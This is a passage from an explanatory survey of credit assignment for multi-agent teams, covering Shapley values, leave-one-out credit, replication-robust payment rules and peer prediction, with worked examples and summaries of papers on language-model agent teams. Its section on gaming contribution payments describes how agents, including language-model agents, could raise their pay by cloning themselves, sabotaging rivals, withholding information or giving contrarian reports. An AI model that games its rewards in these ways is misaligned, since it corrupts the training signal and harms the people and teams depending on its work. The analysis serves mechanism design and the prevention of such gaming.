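Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by having a language model read the transcript of one run. For each point in the final output that earned marks, the model traces which agents' statements support it. In one of their medical examples, a diagnosis worth 10 marks follows either from the work of A and B together or from C's work alone. Any group that contains C, or both A and B, is therefore worth 10 marks. The Shapley formula gives C 6.67 marks and A and B 1.67 each. The axioms still determine how the marks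 are divided, but the value of each group now depends on a language model's reading of the transcript.

They tested the method on 50 cases from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical answers against lists of criteria. Three agents worked independently on separate parts of each case, so Jiang and colleagues could grade every combination of their answers and calculate the exact Shapley values for comparison:

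| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Total error | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.000 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Transcript method | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Overall judgement by a language model | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

The exact values also have weaknesses, because a language model did the grading. It graded a sample of 206 criteria three times, and gave inconsistent grades on 5% of them for the full team's answer and on 22% for at least one combination of agents. Jiang and colleagues dropped such criteria from the main comparison, but a payer who uses exact Shapley values in practice would have to deal with them, and each extra group to grade adds another chance of error. With four agents, the transcript method's rank correlation fell to 0.665, though leave-one-out did worse, at 0.443.

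Jiang and colleagues also gave each role an identical clone and added up the credit by role. Leave-one-out credit fell to zero for every role, since a clone could always replace the agent that was removed. They report identical figures for the transcript method with and without clones, so the figures with clones are not separate evidence that the method handles duplicates. In one error they describe, both A and B had named the likely cause of a patient's skin ulcers but the method credited only A, which suggests that it may not handle them.

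In a second experiment, they planted errors in one agent's output at a time, across four kinds of workflow. The damage from medium and strong errors matched the credits well, with an average rank correlation of 0.868, although some agents with little credit could still ruin the result. When they changed the model that read the transcripts, the agents' ranking stayed similar (correlations of 0.82 to 0.96), but the amounts of credit varied more. This variation matters for payments, which depend on the amounts, but an engineer looking for the weak point in a team may need only the ranking.

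### Leave-one-out credit under Shapley's name

Some methods named after Shapley compute something else. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a way to train a planner that splits a question into subtasks and the workers that carry them out with search and other tools. One language model plays all the roles. Each agent's reward combines three parts: whether the final answer is correct, whether the agent's tool calls were valid, and a "Shapley-based" credit. The paper gives the full Shapley formula, but calls it intractable in this setting and calculates a worker's credit as

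credit = R(full run) − R(run with this worker masked),

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This is the leave-one-out score, a single term of the Shapley average.

The difference matters whenever workers overlap or depend on each other. Suppose two workers find the same essential fact. Masking either worker leaves the answer correct, so each gets 0. If they find two different facts and the answer needs both, each gets 1. The Shapley value would give each worker 0.5 in both cases. SHARP's planner receives a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero, so it gets no credit for having two workers check each other successfully.

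The training results are positive, but SHARP's gain over the strongest multi-agent rival is smaller than the 14.05% average improvement over multi-agent methods claimed in the abstract. Across four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56 and that rival averaged 30.81. On one benchmark, MuSiQue, where questions need several steps of reasoning, SHARP scored 50.76. It scored 47.00 without the credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only and 48.00 with credit for the workers only.

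After training, 12.96% of the workers had positive credit, up from 11.03%, and 4.40% had negative credit, down from 5.48%. The other 83% or so had zero credit, which *Who Deserves the Reward?* takes as a sign that much of the work may be redundant or neutral. Leave-one-out credit cannot distinguish redundant work from neutral work, but a Shapley value could, because a worker who duplicates a useful finding earns a share of the credit for it, while a worker who contributes nothing useful earns none.

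In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the agents negotiate the division themselves. In their example, one agent must lose 1 by pulling a lever so that another can escape through a door and gain 10. Together they gain 9, and neither can succeed alone, so the Shapley value is 4.5 each and the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5. For longer tasks, however, the paper's formula averages the same leave-one-out difference over all groups, so it gives the leave-one-out score. If each agent alone would earn nothing, this formula would let both claim the full 9. The agents also estimate their own shares, so a self-interested one has a reason to exaggerate.

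### Sharing credit among duplicate solutions

In *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) assign actual Shapley values to several attempts by one model at the same mathematics problem. In training, such a model writes a group of solutions, and a program rewards the correct ones. If every correct solution earns the same reward, the model tends to settle on a few familiar methods. Chen and colleagues instead treat the attempts as a team whose value depends on how many different correct solutions it contains.

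A separate program turns each correct solution into a vector of length 1 that represents its meaning, while an incorrect solution counts as zero. The value of a group S is

v(S) = log det(I + ηL),

where I is the identity matrix, L lists the similarities between the solutions in S, and η is a positive constant. The formula gives k log(1 + η) for k correct solutions with nothing in common, but only log(1 + ηk) for k identical ones. Chen and colleagues prove that each of M identical correct solutions has a Shapley value of

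φ = (1/M) log(1 + ηM).

This holds exactly when no other correct solution overlaps with them. With η = 1 and natural logarithms, a solution that stands alone earns 0.69, each of two identical solutions earns 0.55 and each of eight earns 0.27. Leave-one-out credit would be 0.41 for each of two identical solutions and 0.12 for each of eight. It was zero for A and B, but it stays positive here because a repeated solution still adds a little value under this formula.

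Chen and colleagues then divide the original total reward in proportion to these values. They calculate a group's value by applying a simple formula to existing texts, so no reruns are needed. They calculate Shapley values exactly for groups of up to eight attempts and sample orderings of the attempts for larger groups. In a test with eight attempts, the procedure added 3.7 seconds to a training step of 317 seconds.

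Chen and colleagues trained two small Qwen models this way. The larger one averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.3% under equal rewards and 44.4% for the best rival method that encourages variety. In a separate comparison, replacing Shapley values with leave-one-out credit lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 48.2%, and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct from 66.5% to 64.1%. These gaps are small, and the paper reports no margins of error for them. Removing the link between variety and correctness lowered accuracy much more, to 43.6%. The evidence for rewarding variety only among correct solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence for using Shapley values instead of leave-one-out credit.

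### Rarity weighting

A simpler way to reward variety is to weight each correct solution by how rare its strategy is. A grader, which can be another language model, sorts the solutions by strategy, and each correct solution's reward is divided by the number that share its strategy. Suppose a model produces five correct solutions, four of them identical and one entirely different. If the total reward stays at 5 and η = 1, the rules divide it as follows:

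| Rule | Each of the four identical solutions | The different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley shares | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| Leave-one-out shares | 0.70 | 2.19 |
| Rarity weights | 0.63 | 2.50 |

Rarity weighting is easy to compute because it doesn't require valuing any group, but it depends entirely on how the grader sorts the solutions. It also ignores partial overlap. Suppose two solutions have nothing in common and a third lies halfway between them. A grader may count three equally rare strategies, but under Chen and colleagues' formula the third solution adds only 0.41 to the other two, compared with 0.69 if it were entirely new.

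The larger difference is that rarity weighting counts how many agents use a strategy, while marginal contribution measures what the group would lose without a particular agent. Suppose a coin-tossing agent joins the running example, and the payer divides the reward for each correct answer by the number of agents with the same source. A and B are right 80% of the time and share a source, so each earns 0.4 on average. The coin-tosser is right half the time and shares its source with nobody, so it earns 0.5, although it contributes no information. This matters more for yes-or-no questions than for mathematics problems with many possible answers, where a random guess is rarely correct.

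## How agents can game contribution payments

An agent that knows how the payer calculates contributions can try to raise its pay without finding anything out. It can enter copies of itself, damage other agents' work, withhold what it knows, or disagree for the sake of disagreeing. Whether each tactic raises its pay depends on the payment rule, and often on whether the signals are substitutes or complements.

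### Cloning

Suppose the group contains only A and C. A's Shapley payment averages the 0.278 bits it adds when it arrives first and the 0.236 it adds when it arrives second, which gives 0.257. C gets 0.098. If A's owner now enters a clone, C arrives first in only a third of the orders, so the owner collects ⅔ × 0.278 + ⅓ × 0.236 = 0.264. With k clones the owner's total is

0.278 − 0.042 / (k + 2).

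The total approaches 0.278, the newspaper's value if C did not exist, and C's pay falls towards 0.077. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that this pattern is general for substitutes. As an owner adds clones, its total never falls and approaches its stand-alone value, with the largest gain coming from the first clone.

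The gain against C is small because the two signals overlap little. A clone takes much more from an agent with the same information. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives an example in which two sellers offer identical data and each gets half the revenue. If one of them enters a second copy, that seller gets two thirds. When A, B and C are all present, one clone of A raises its owner's total from 0.132 to 0.178 bits and cuts B's to 0.089. Cloning lowers an agent's total when the signals are complements. If one of the two coin-tossers enters a clone, its total falls from a half to a third of a bit, because the other toss now completes the pair in two thirds of the orders.

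C can also clone A if it can see A's report or find the newspaper. In the group of two, C's owner would then collect 0.091 bits for C and 0.132 for the copy, a total of 0.223 instead of 0.098. A's payment would drop from 0.257 to 0.132.

Leave-one-out payments remove the profit from cloning, but they let an agent cut a rival's pay by cloning it. If A's owner clones A, the owner's pay falls from 0.236 bits to zero. If C enters an exact clone of A, A's pay also falls to zero, while C still earns 0.077 bits. C has a motive to do this because if A gives up and leaves, C can withdraw the clone and earn 0.119 bits on every later question.

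Leave-one-out payments also reward the opposite trick, splitting one piece of information into parts that are useless separately. Suppose an agent knows X, a single bit, for certain. It tosses a coin, reports the result under one name, and reports under another name whether the result matches X. If the payer knows how to combine the two reports, removing either one loses all the information about X, so the agent is paid for two bits instead of one. It can collect more by using more names, whereas Shapley payments would still add up to one bit.

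### Replication-robust rules

Researchers who design markets for data have worked on cloning the longest, because a seller can copy a dataset for nothing. Agarwal and colleagues multiply each seller's Shapley payment by a penalty for similarity:

payment to i = φᵢ × exp(−λ × the sum of i's similarities to the other datasets),

where each similarity lies between 0 and 1. Their condition for a penalty to deter cloning implies that λ must be at least ln 2, at which point every exact copy in the market halves a seller's pay.

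Han and colleagues instead change how much each group counts. The Banzhaf value, an older measure of voting power, is an agent's average contribution over all groups of the others, with every group counted equally. Their own "Robust Shapley value" keeps the Shapley formula but gives less weight to small groups, where a clone is most likely to be the first to bring its information. In the group of A and C, A's owner would earn these amounts in bits:

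| Rule | No clones | One clone | Two clones | Three clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.270 |
| Banzhaf | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.129 |
| Robust Shapley | 0.257 | 0.171 | 0.129 | 0.069 |
| Similarity penalty, λ = ln 2 | 0.218 | 0.112 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.236 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The similarity penalty uses cosine similarity, one of the measures that Agarwal and colleagues suggest, with the answers coded as +1 and −1.)

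All of these corrections give up the guarantee that payments add up to the group's value. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can keep this guarantee and also deter cloning if the payer cannot tell who owns which dataset. In their example, two sellers with identical datasets must get half each. If one of them adds a copy, the payer must pay a third for each of the three identical datasets, so that seller gets two thirds. A payer that can verify ownership avoids the problem by treating everything an owner submits as one agent.

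Without such checks, a payment rule that deters cloning also underpays honest agents who happen to have the same information. If ten agents independently read the same newspaper, the Banzhaf value pays them a total of 0.005 bits for information worth 0.278 bits, the same total it would pay one reader with nine clones.

The similarity penalty also reduces the pay of agents that agree because they are right, and on yes-or-no questions it is heaviest for the most accurate agents. A and C make independent errors, but their answers match 62% of the time, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.24 and costs each of them 15% of its pay. Two independent agents that are each right 90% of the time would lose 36%, while two that are each right 60% of the time would lose 3%.

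None of the three corrections stops C's owner from gaining when C clones A. In the group of two, cloning raises that owner's total from 0.098 to 0.216 bits under the Banzhaf value, from 0.098 to 0.157 under the Robust Shapley value and from 0.083 to 0.121 under the similarity penalty. The tests for robustness compare an owner's pay before and after it copies its own data, so they don't cover this case.

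Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) point out in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* that an owner willing to lose money can still use clones to hurt a rival. With two identical sellers and λ = ln 2, a clone reduces its owner's pay by a third and the other seller's by two thirds. Falconer and colleagues therefore ask for a stricter property, that cloning leave the owner's pay unchanged, and claim that it also protects rivals.

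Falconer and colleagues change how the payer values a group that lacks some of the data. The payer fits one regression model to all the data, so to value a smaller group it has to fill in the missing inputs. Payers usually infer these from the inputs that are present. A clone then earns a share because it predicts the original, even if the model ignores the clone. Falconer and colleagues instead draw each missing input from its overall distribution, regardless of the inputs present, so an input earns money only if the model uses it directly. If a clone is the original plus random noise, the best-fitting model gives the clone a weight of zero, because the original contains the same information without the noise. The clone earns nothing and everybody else's pay stays the same.

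This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because noise makes the clone distinguishable from the original. An exact copy has no noise, and if the model splits the weight evenly, the copier earns as much as the source. The method can also be unreliable when inputs are strongly correlated and data are scarce. Filling in inputs independently produces combinations that were not in the training data, and the estimated weights become erratic, as do the payments based on them.

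Two other approaches suit narrower settings. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) treats the similarity penalty as a heuristic and proposes a different payment scheme, but according to Falconer and colleagues, that scheme requires every seller to have its own prediction task. For language-model teams, the transcript method of Jiang and colleagues discards any chain of support that contains a shorter sufficient one, so an agent earns nothing by needlessly rewording another agent's evidence. An exact clone still keeps its share, because its chain is just as short as the original.

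### Sabotage

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training language-model agents with Shapley payments. They argue that an agent can't raise its share by sabotaging others, because sabotage shrinks the total to be divided. They also say duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing. The paper is conceptual and supports both claims with citations instead of a calculation.

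The running example contradicts both. Under Shapley payments, B duplicates A but earns 0.132 bits, more than the 0.091 bits C earns for new information. If C makes A and B useless, the group's value falls from 0.355 to 0.119 bits, but C's Shapley payment rises from 0.091 to 0.119 bits because C receives all of the remaining value. C's leave-one-out payment also rises, from 0.077 to 0.119 bits.

For two agents, C's Shapley payment is

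φ(C) = ½ [v(C) + v(A and C) − v(A)].

Sabotaging A lowers both of the last two terms, and C gains if v(A) falls by more than v(A and C), as happens when A and C are substitutes and the sabotage makes A worthless. Yang and colleagues' claim is correct for complements. For example, a coin-tosser that ruins the other's toss cuts its own pay from half a bit to zero. Yang and colleagues illustrate their claim with a planner, an analyst and an agent that queries a database. These agents largely depend on one another, so sabotage looks unprofitable in that example.

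C gains even more if the payer doesn't notice. Suppose C plants false stories in the newspaper, so that the newspaper is right only half the time, while the payer still treats it as 80% accurate. The group's forecast scores 0.160 bits worse than a constant 50%. C's leave-one-out payment rises to 0.162 bits and its Shapley payment to 0.147, because C gets credit for partly correcting an error that it caused. The proof that leave-one-out payments align an agent's interests with the group's assumes that the agent can't affect the baseline, but C affects it here by corrupting the newspaper.

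C's payment therefore depends on how the payer calculates the scores of the missing groups. If the payer only ignores C's stored report, A's damaged report stays in the baseline and C profits. If the payer reruns the task without C and the damage disappears, A and B together are worth 0.278 bits again. The group with C still scores 0.160 bits worse than a constant 50%, so C's leave-one-out payment becomes −0.438 and its Shapley payment −0.253. Yang and colleagues rerun the task by replaying the transcript up to the absent agent's first message and letting the remaining agents continue. This catches a planner that misleads the others during the task, but not damage that persists after the agent responsible is removed, such as a corrupted shared file or source.

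### Withholding and timing

Under a market scoring rule, each of the two coin-tossers waits for the other, because only the second to report earns anything. An honest forecast from either agent would not break the deadlock, because it is 50% whichever side the agent's coin shows and so reveals nothing. The first agent could signal its toss by forecasting 51% if it was heads and 49% if it was tails. It would lose about 0.0003 bits in expectation, but the other agent would then earn the whole bit.

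With substitutes, C instead has an incentive to hurry, because it earns more by reporting before A. Chen and Waggoner show that this contrast holds generally in prediction markets with a market scoring rule. In every equilibrium, traders reveal what they know immediately if their signals are substitutes in a strict, strong sense, and delay as long as possible if their signals are complements in the corresponding sense. If the signals are not strong substitutes, some orders of arrival have no equilibrium in which traders reveal everything immediately.

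Many real groups of signals fall between these cases, and there are fewer theoretical results about them. According to *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020), results for a market in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again usually extend to larger markets when everybody rushes or everybody delays. For signals in between, analyzing a market with even one more trade by Bob may require new methods.

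A payer can avoid the waiting game by collecting the reports privately and using Shapley or leave-one-out payments, which don't depend on who reports first. But these payments still discourage agents from sharing their methods, even when sharing would protect the group against losing an agent. In the group of A and C, suppose A tells C that its information comes from the newspaper, and C starts reading it as well as using its own source. On every later question, A's leave-one-out payment falls from 0.236 bits to zero, and its Shapley payment falls from 0.257 to 0.139.

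### Contrarian reports

C gains on average only by reporting its own signal, which earns it a leave-one-out payment of 0.077 bits. Its largest payment, 0.881 bits, comes when it is right and A and B are wrong, but disagreeing with them every time would lose it 0.097 bits on average. The payer, which still treats C's reports as honest signals, would pay it 0.881 bits in the 20% of cases where A is wrong and charge it 0.341 in the other 80%. Always agreeing with A would lose it 0.069 bits on average.

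Disagreeing for its own sake loses money here because the payer uses a proper score, combines the reports correctly and pays in proportion to the result. A prize for the best answer doesn't pay in proportion, so it can reward such disagreement. Suppose ten agents have read the same newspaper, which is right 80% of the time, and all those who answer correctly share a prize of 1. If all ten give the newspaper's answer, each expects 0.8 / 10 = 0.08. An agent that gives the opposite answer instead expects 0.2, because it wins the whole prize whenever the newspaper is wrong. In equilibrium each agent expects 0.1, and the payer receives eight reports that match the newspaper and two that contradict it, even though all ten agents have the same information.

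If agents submit forecasts and only the best score wins a prize, they have an incentive to exaggerate. When nine agents forecast 80%, the tenth can win the whole prize 80% of the time by forecasting 81%. The others then have a reason to forecast even higher.

Paying for rarity by dividing the reward for a correct answer equally among the agents who gave it is the same rule as the shared prize, so it has the same flaw. A separate bonus for disagreement is worse, because an agent can collect it even when it is wrong. If a correct answer earns 1, an agent that believes its answer at 80% will switch to the opposite answer for a bonus above 0.6. An agent that believes its answer at 55% will switch for anything above 0.1, so even a small bonus distorts reports on difficult questions. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize diversity bonuses in language model training for adding reward that is not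 necessarily linked to correctness.

Their own method removes the incentive to give a wrong answer by making the total reward equal to the number of correct answers. In the newspaper example, ten agents that agree share 10 if they are right, so each expects 0.8, while a lone dissenter still expects 0.2. But the method encourages agents to take risks in how they reach the answer. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a problem use the same reliable method. With η = 1, the eighth earns 1 by using that method too, or 2 by succeeding with a method that has nothing in common with it. It therefore earns more on average from any such method with more than a 50% chance of success, even though the familiar one is certain to work. That risk may be acceptable in training, where the aim is to discover new methods, but less so when somebody needs the answer.

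### What each rule costs the payer

Payments are zero-sum if they always add up to zero, so that agents can gain only at one another's expense. A payer can make separate scores zero-sum by paying each agent its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Honest forecasting stays optimal because an agent's report does not affect the others' scores. But in the running example, A and B each gain 0.080 bits, while C, the only agent with something to add to A's report, loses 0.159. C also gains half a bit for every bit that a rival's score falls, which directly rewards sabotage. With a fixed prize, agents also gain only at one another's expense, although the total paid is positive.

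The table compares total payments with what the information is worth to the payer, in bits:

| Rule | A, B and C (worth 0.355) | Two coin tosses (worth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0.675 | 0 |
| Own score minus the others' average | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.077 | 2 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.355 | 1, if the first toss is revealed |
| Shapley | 0.355 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.344 | 1 |
| Robust Shapley | 0.242 | 1 |
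| Similarity penalty, λ = ln 2 | 0.177 | 1 |

Only the market scoring rule and Shapley payments balance the budget in both cases. Leave-one-out payments exceed the budget whenever agents depend on one another, and the excess grows with the size of the group. If X depends on whether the number of heads in ten tosses is odd or even, removing any one toss removes all the information about X, so the payer owes one bit for each toss, or ten bits in total, for one bit of information.

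The payer can recover the excess by charging each agent a fixed entry fee, which doesn't change what agents do once they have joined. In the two-toss case, a fee of half a bit each brings the total payment down to one bit, and each agent still loses a full bit by failing to report. But the payer has to know in advance how the agents' signals relate to each other. A, B and C wouldn't join if charged the same fee, because each expects to earn less than half a bit.

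## Peer prediction: scoring a report against other agents' reports

To calculate any of the contribution payments above, the payer needs the correct answer, which often nobody has. A restaurant's quality has no agreed measure, and it may take ten years to learn whether a research proposal was worthwhile. In peer prediction, the payer instead scores each report by its statistical relation to other agents' reports on the same question.

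### Turning a report into a forecast

The simplest substitute for checking reports against the correct answer is to pay agents whenever their reports match, but this discourages them from reporting unusual experiences. Suppose half of all restaurants are good. A diner has a good meal 85% of the time at a good restaurant and 45% of the time at a bad one, so 65% of all meals are good. A diner who has just had a bad meal still gives the next diner a 54% chance of a good one. If paid for matching the next diner's report, this diner does best by reporting a good meal.

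Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), whose numbers these are, proposed a remedy in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* and named it the peer-prediction method (the final version appeared in 2005). The payer works out what a report implies about a peer's report, then scores that implied forecast with a proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score,

payment to i = log₂ g(peer's report | i's report),

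where g is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that a peer has one signal given that agent i has the other. A report of a good meal implies a 71% chance that the peer also had a good meal, and a report of a bad meal implies 54%. The payments in bits are therefore:

| Diner's report | Peer reports a good meal | Peer reports a bad meal |
|---|---|---|
| Good meal | −0.491 | −1.794 |
| Bad meal | −0.900 | −1.107 |

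A diner who had a bad meal expects a score of 0.54 × (−0.900) + 0.46 × (−1.107) = −0.996 from an honest report and −1.096 from claiming a good meal. A diner who had a good meal expects −0.867 from honesty and −0.960 from lying. Honesty has the higher expected score in both cases because an honest report makes the payer's forecast equal to the diner's own belief, which maximizes the expected value of a proper score. The diner doesn't have to calculate anything, but must trust the payer to do it correctly. The diner must also expect the peer to be honest, so honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

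The payer can adjust the payments without changing this result. Adding 1.794 to every payment ensures that no diner owes money. Multiplying the payments by a large enough factor makes eating the meal worth the effort. A diner who skips the meal does best by always reporting a good one, which earns −0.947 on average, while eating and reporting honestly earns −0.912. If eating the meal is 10 cents' worth of trouble, the payer must offer about $2.90 per bit to cover it. With at least three agents, the payer can also balance its budget by charging each agent another agent's score, chosen so that no agent can influence its own charge.

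Agents can also report in sequence, each scored against the next, so that later agents can use earlier reports, as diners use earlier reviews. But the last agent has no successor and so no reason to be honest. The agent before it then can't rely on being scored against an honest report, and the same problem spreads back to the first agent. Miller and colleagues avoid this by keeping the last few reports secret and scoring them against one another in a ring.

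### What the payer has to know

The payer needs to know how common good and bad restaurants are and how often each produces a good meal. The proof also assumes that all diners share these beliefs, that their experiences are independent once the restaurant's quality is fixed, and that they care only about their average payment. Finally, different signals must lead to different beliefs about the peer. Miller and colleagues show that they do, except by coincidence.

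The rule can fail if the payer's knowledge is wrong. With the payments in the table, a diner does best by reporting a good meal whenever they think the chance that the peer had a good meal is above 63%. That cutoff works because diners who had a bad meal put the chance at 54%, and those who had a good meal put it at 71%. If 80% of restaurants are in fact good and the diners know it, even a diner who had a bad meal puts the chance at 66%. Every diner then reports a good meal, and the payer learns nothing from the reports.

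### When everyone gives the same answer

Diners can also all report good meals regardless of what their meals were like. Each then earns −0.491, compared with an average of −0.912 when everyone reports honestly. No diner gains by deviating, because reporting a bad meal when the peer reports a good one pays −0.900. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern in which agents earn money for reports that do not depend on their signals. Everyone reporting a bad meal is also an equilibrium, but it pays only −1.107.

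Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett observe that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of the original method. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a result by Jurca and Faltings that no choice of payments can fix this for two agents, one question and two possible answers. When the agents' signals tend to agree, honesty pays only if an agent earns more by matching its peer than by not matching, whichever answer the peer gives. Honest agents sometimes fail to match, so on average they earn less than the larger of the two matching payments. They could guarantee themselves that larger payment by both always giving the answer that earns it.

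Payments that depend on three or more peers can remove these patterns or make them unattractive. For example, the payer can offer the highest payment to an agent that agrees with most but not all of its peers. Miller and colleagues expected agents to settle on honesty even without such payments, since agents can rarely communicate and many prefer to tell the truth.

### The trick-or-treat experiment

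Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested that expectation with nearly 2,000 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each worker played a child who visits a house on Halloween and secretly receives one sweet. The house is equally likely to be one of two types, one giving out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, with gummy bears otherwise. A clown asks each child which sweet they received and pays them according to everybody's answers. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. Players could see a summary of the others' earlier claims but could not talk to each other. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

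Gao and colleagues tried four payment tables, with just over 100 games each:

| Payment table | Pay per round if all give the same answer | Expected pay if all are honest | Games that settled on an uninformative pattern | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, M&M's pay more | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | about 46% on "M&M's" | at most 5% |
| One peer, both answers pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on "gummy bears" | under 4% |
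| Three peers, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | under 5% on a three-to-one split, 11% on random answers | none |
| Three peers, unanimity pays little | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% on "M&M's" | none |

In the second version, players had no financial reason to prefer gummy bears to M&M's. But gummy bears were slightly more common (55% of sweets), and players wrote afterwards that they had used this to coordinate. The last two versions largely stopped people from coordinating, but didn't make them honest. In the third version, more than half the players answered almost at random, perhaps because the table was hard to understand.

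Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them were honest in every round, although the payment didn't reward honesty. This suggests that peer payments can make honest people strategic, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because these players also had no partners.

The set-up also made coordination easier than it would be among strangers who review a restaurant once. The players faced the same partners repeatedly, and the instructions stressed that false claims were acceptable. Honest reporting took no effort, so the experiment could not show whether peer payments make people work harder, which is a main reason for using them. Gao and colleagues accept that the payments may suit tasks where honesty is much harder than scheming. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem,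 but its questions had many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same one.

### Subtracting agreement across questions

If agents answer many similar questions, the payer can tell whether they agree because of what they saw or because they always say the same thing. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a rule for this in 2013. The payer picks a question that two agents both answered, and two further questions, one answered by each agent. It pays

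1 if the agents agree on the shared question, minus 1 if agent 1's answer to question k equals agent 2's answer to question l,

where k and l are different questions. Two agents that always report a good meal match on the shared question and also across the other two, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that ignores its signals earns zero on average even if its peer is honest, because it agrees with the peer just as often across questions as on the same one.

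The subtraction also rewards the diner with the bad meal for saying so. Reporting a bad meal gives that diner a 46% chance of matching an honest peer at the same restaurant and a 35% chance across restaurants, so the expected score is 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11. Claiming a good meal gives 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11. The rule effectively sets the cutoff at 65%, the overall share of good meals. This share must lie between the diner's two possible beliefs about a peer, because those beliefs average out to it. The payer no longer has to know how common good restaurants are, because the answers to the other questions provide this information.

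When there are two possible answers and the agents' signals tend to agree, honesty earns strictly more under this rule than any other pair of strategies, except that both agents can swap the two answers and earn the same. Shnayder and colleagues state the rule for at least three questions, and Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) note in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that two are enough. The agents must not know which question is the shared one that earns the bonus.

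### Answers that resemble one another

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can go wrong with more than two answers. Suppose two graders mark essays as poor, fair or good, and an essay that one grader finds poor is more likely than average to strike the other as fair. Shnayder and colleagues describe such patterns with the Delta matrix:

Δ(a, b) = P(agent 1 has signal a and agent 2 has signal b) − P(agent 1 has a) × P(agent 2 has b).

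A positive entry means that the two signals occur together on the same question more often than chance would produce. Here is an example in which 30% of essays strike a grader as poor, 30% as fair and 40% as good:

| Grader 1 / Grader 2 | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Fair | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| Good | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.16 |

If the payer counts only identical grades as agreement, honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.26. If both call every fair essay poor, they also earn the two entries of 0.03, for a total of 0.32. The scheme therefore pays them more for hiding the difference between fair and poor essays, even though they can see it.

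Shnayder and colleagues' Correlated Agreement rule removes this reason by treating any two answers with a positive Delta entry as agreeing:

payment = S(answers to the shared question) − S(answers to two different questions),

where S is 1 if the Delta entry for the two answers is positive and 0 otherwise. Honest graders now earn the sum of all positive entries, 0.32. No strategy can earn more, because every strategy pays a sum of some of the Delta entries, and the honest sum already includes all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. An agent that always gives the same answer earns zero, because each row and column of the matrix adds up to zero.

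This guarantee is weaker than Dasgupta and Ghosh's. Honest reporting always earns more than answering without looking, but other strategies may earn just as much as honesty. In the example, graders who merge poor and fair still earn 0.32, the same as honest graders, so the rule gives them no incentive to keep the two grades apart. Such ties are sometimes unavoidable. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for certain Delta matrices, no scoring table of this kind, even one built with full knowledge of the probabilities, can make honesty strictly better than every other strategy except relabelling.

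They used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 grading questions, to check how often these complications arise. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs a condition that held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Correlated Agreement could separate all the grades on roughly half of the questions. These estimates assume that the students graded honestly, although nobody had paid them to do so.

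The payer needs only two or three questions if it knows the signs of the Delta matrix. Otherwise it can estimate the signs from the reports by splitting the questions into two halves and scoring each half with signs estimated from the other. Shnayder and colleagues prove that on the order of n³ log(1/δ)/ε² questions, where n is the number of possible answers, are enough to ensure with probability 1 − δ that no strategy beats honesty by more than ε.

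### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck pay an agent the mutual information between its reports and a peer's:

payment to i = I(Rᵢ; Rⱼ),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two agents' reports. The payer estimates the probabilities it needs from the shares of questions on which each combination of reports occurs. An agent can discard information by misreporting, but cannot create information about a signal it has not seen. Altering its reports therefore never raises the payment, whatever the peer does. If an agent always gives the same answer, its reports are independent of its peer's, so the payment is zero. In the running example, A and C earn 0.042 bits per question when paired, while A and B, who share a newspaper, earn a full bit.

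Mutual information is one of a family of measures that share these properties. Total variation is another, and it gives exactly the average payment of Correlated Agreement. If no two signals are different names for the same thing, honesty pays strictly more than every other pattern except relabelling.

The proof requires an unlimited number of questions, because the payer has to estimate the probabilities. Over 20 questions, two agents that guess at random appear by chance to share about 0.04 bits, as much as A and C really share. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this affects incentives. An agent that happens to observe "yes" on every question knows that it will earn nothing by reporting honestly, but that it might get a positive payment if it changes a few answers to "no".

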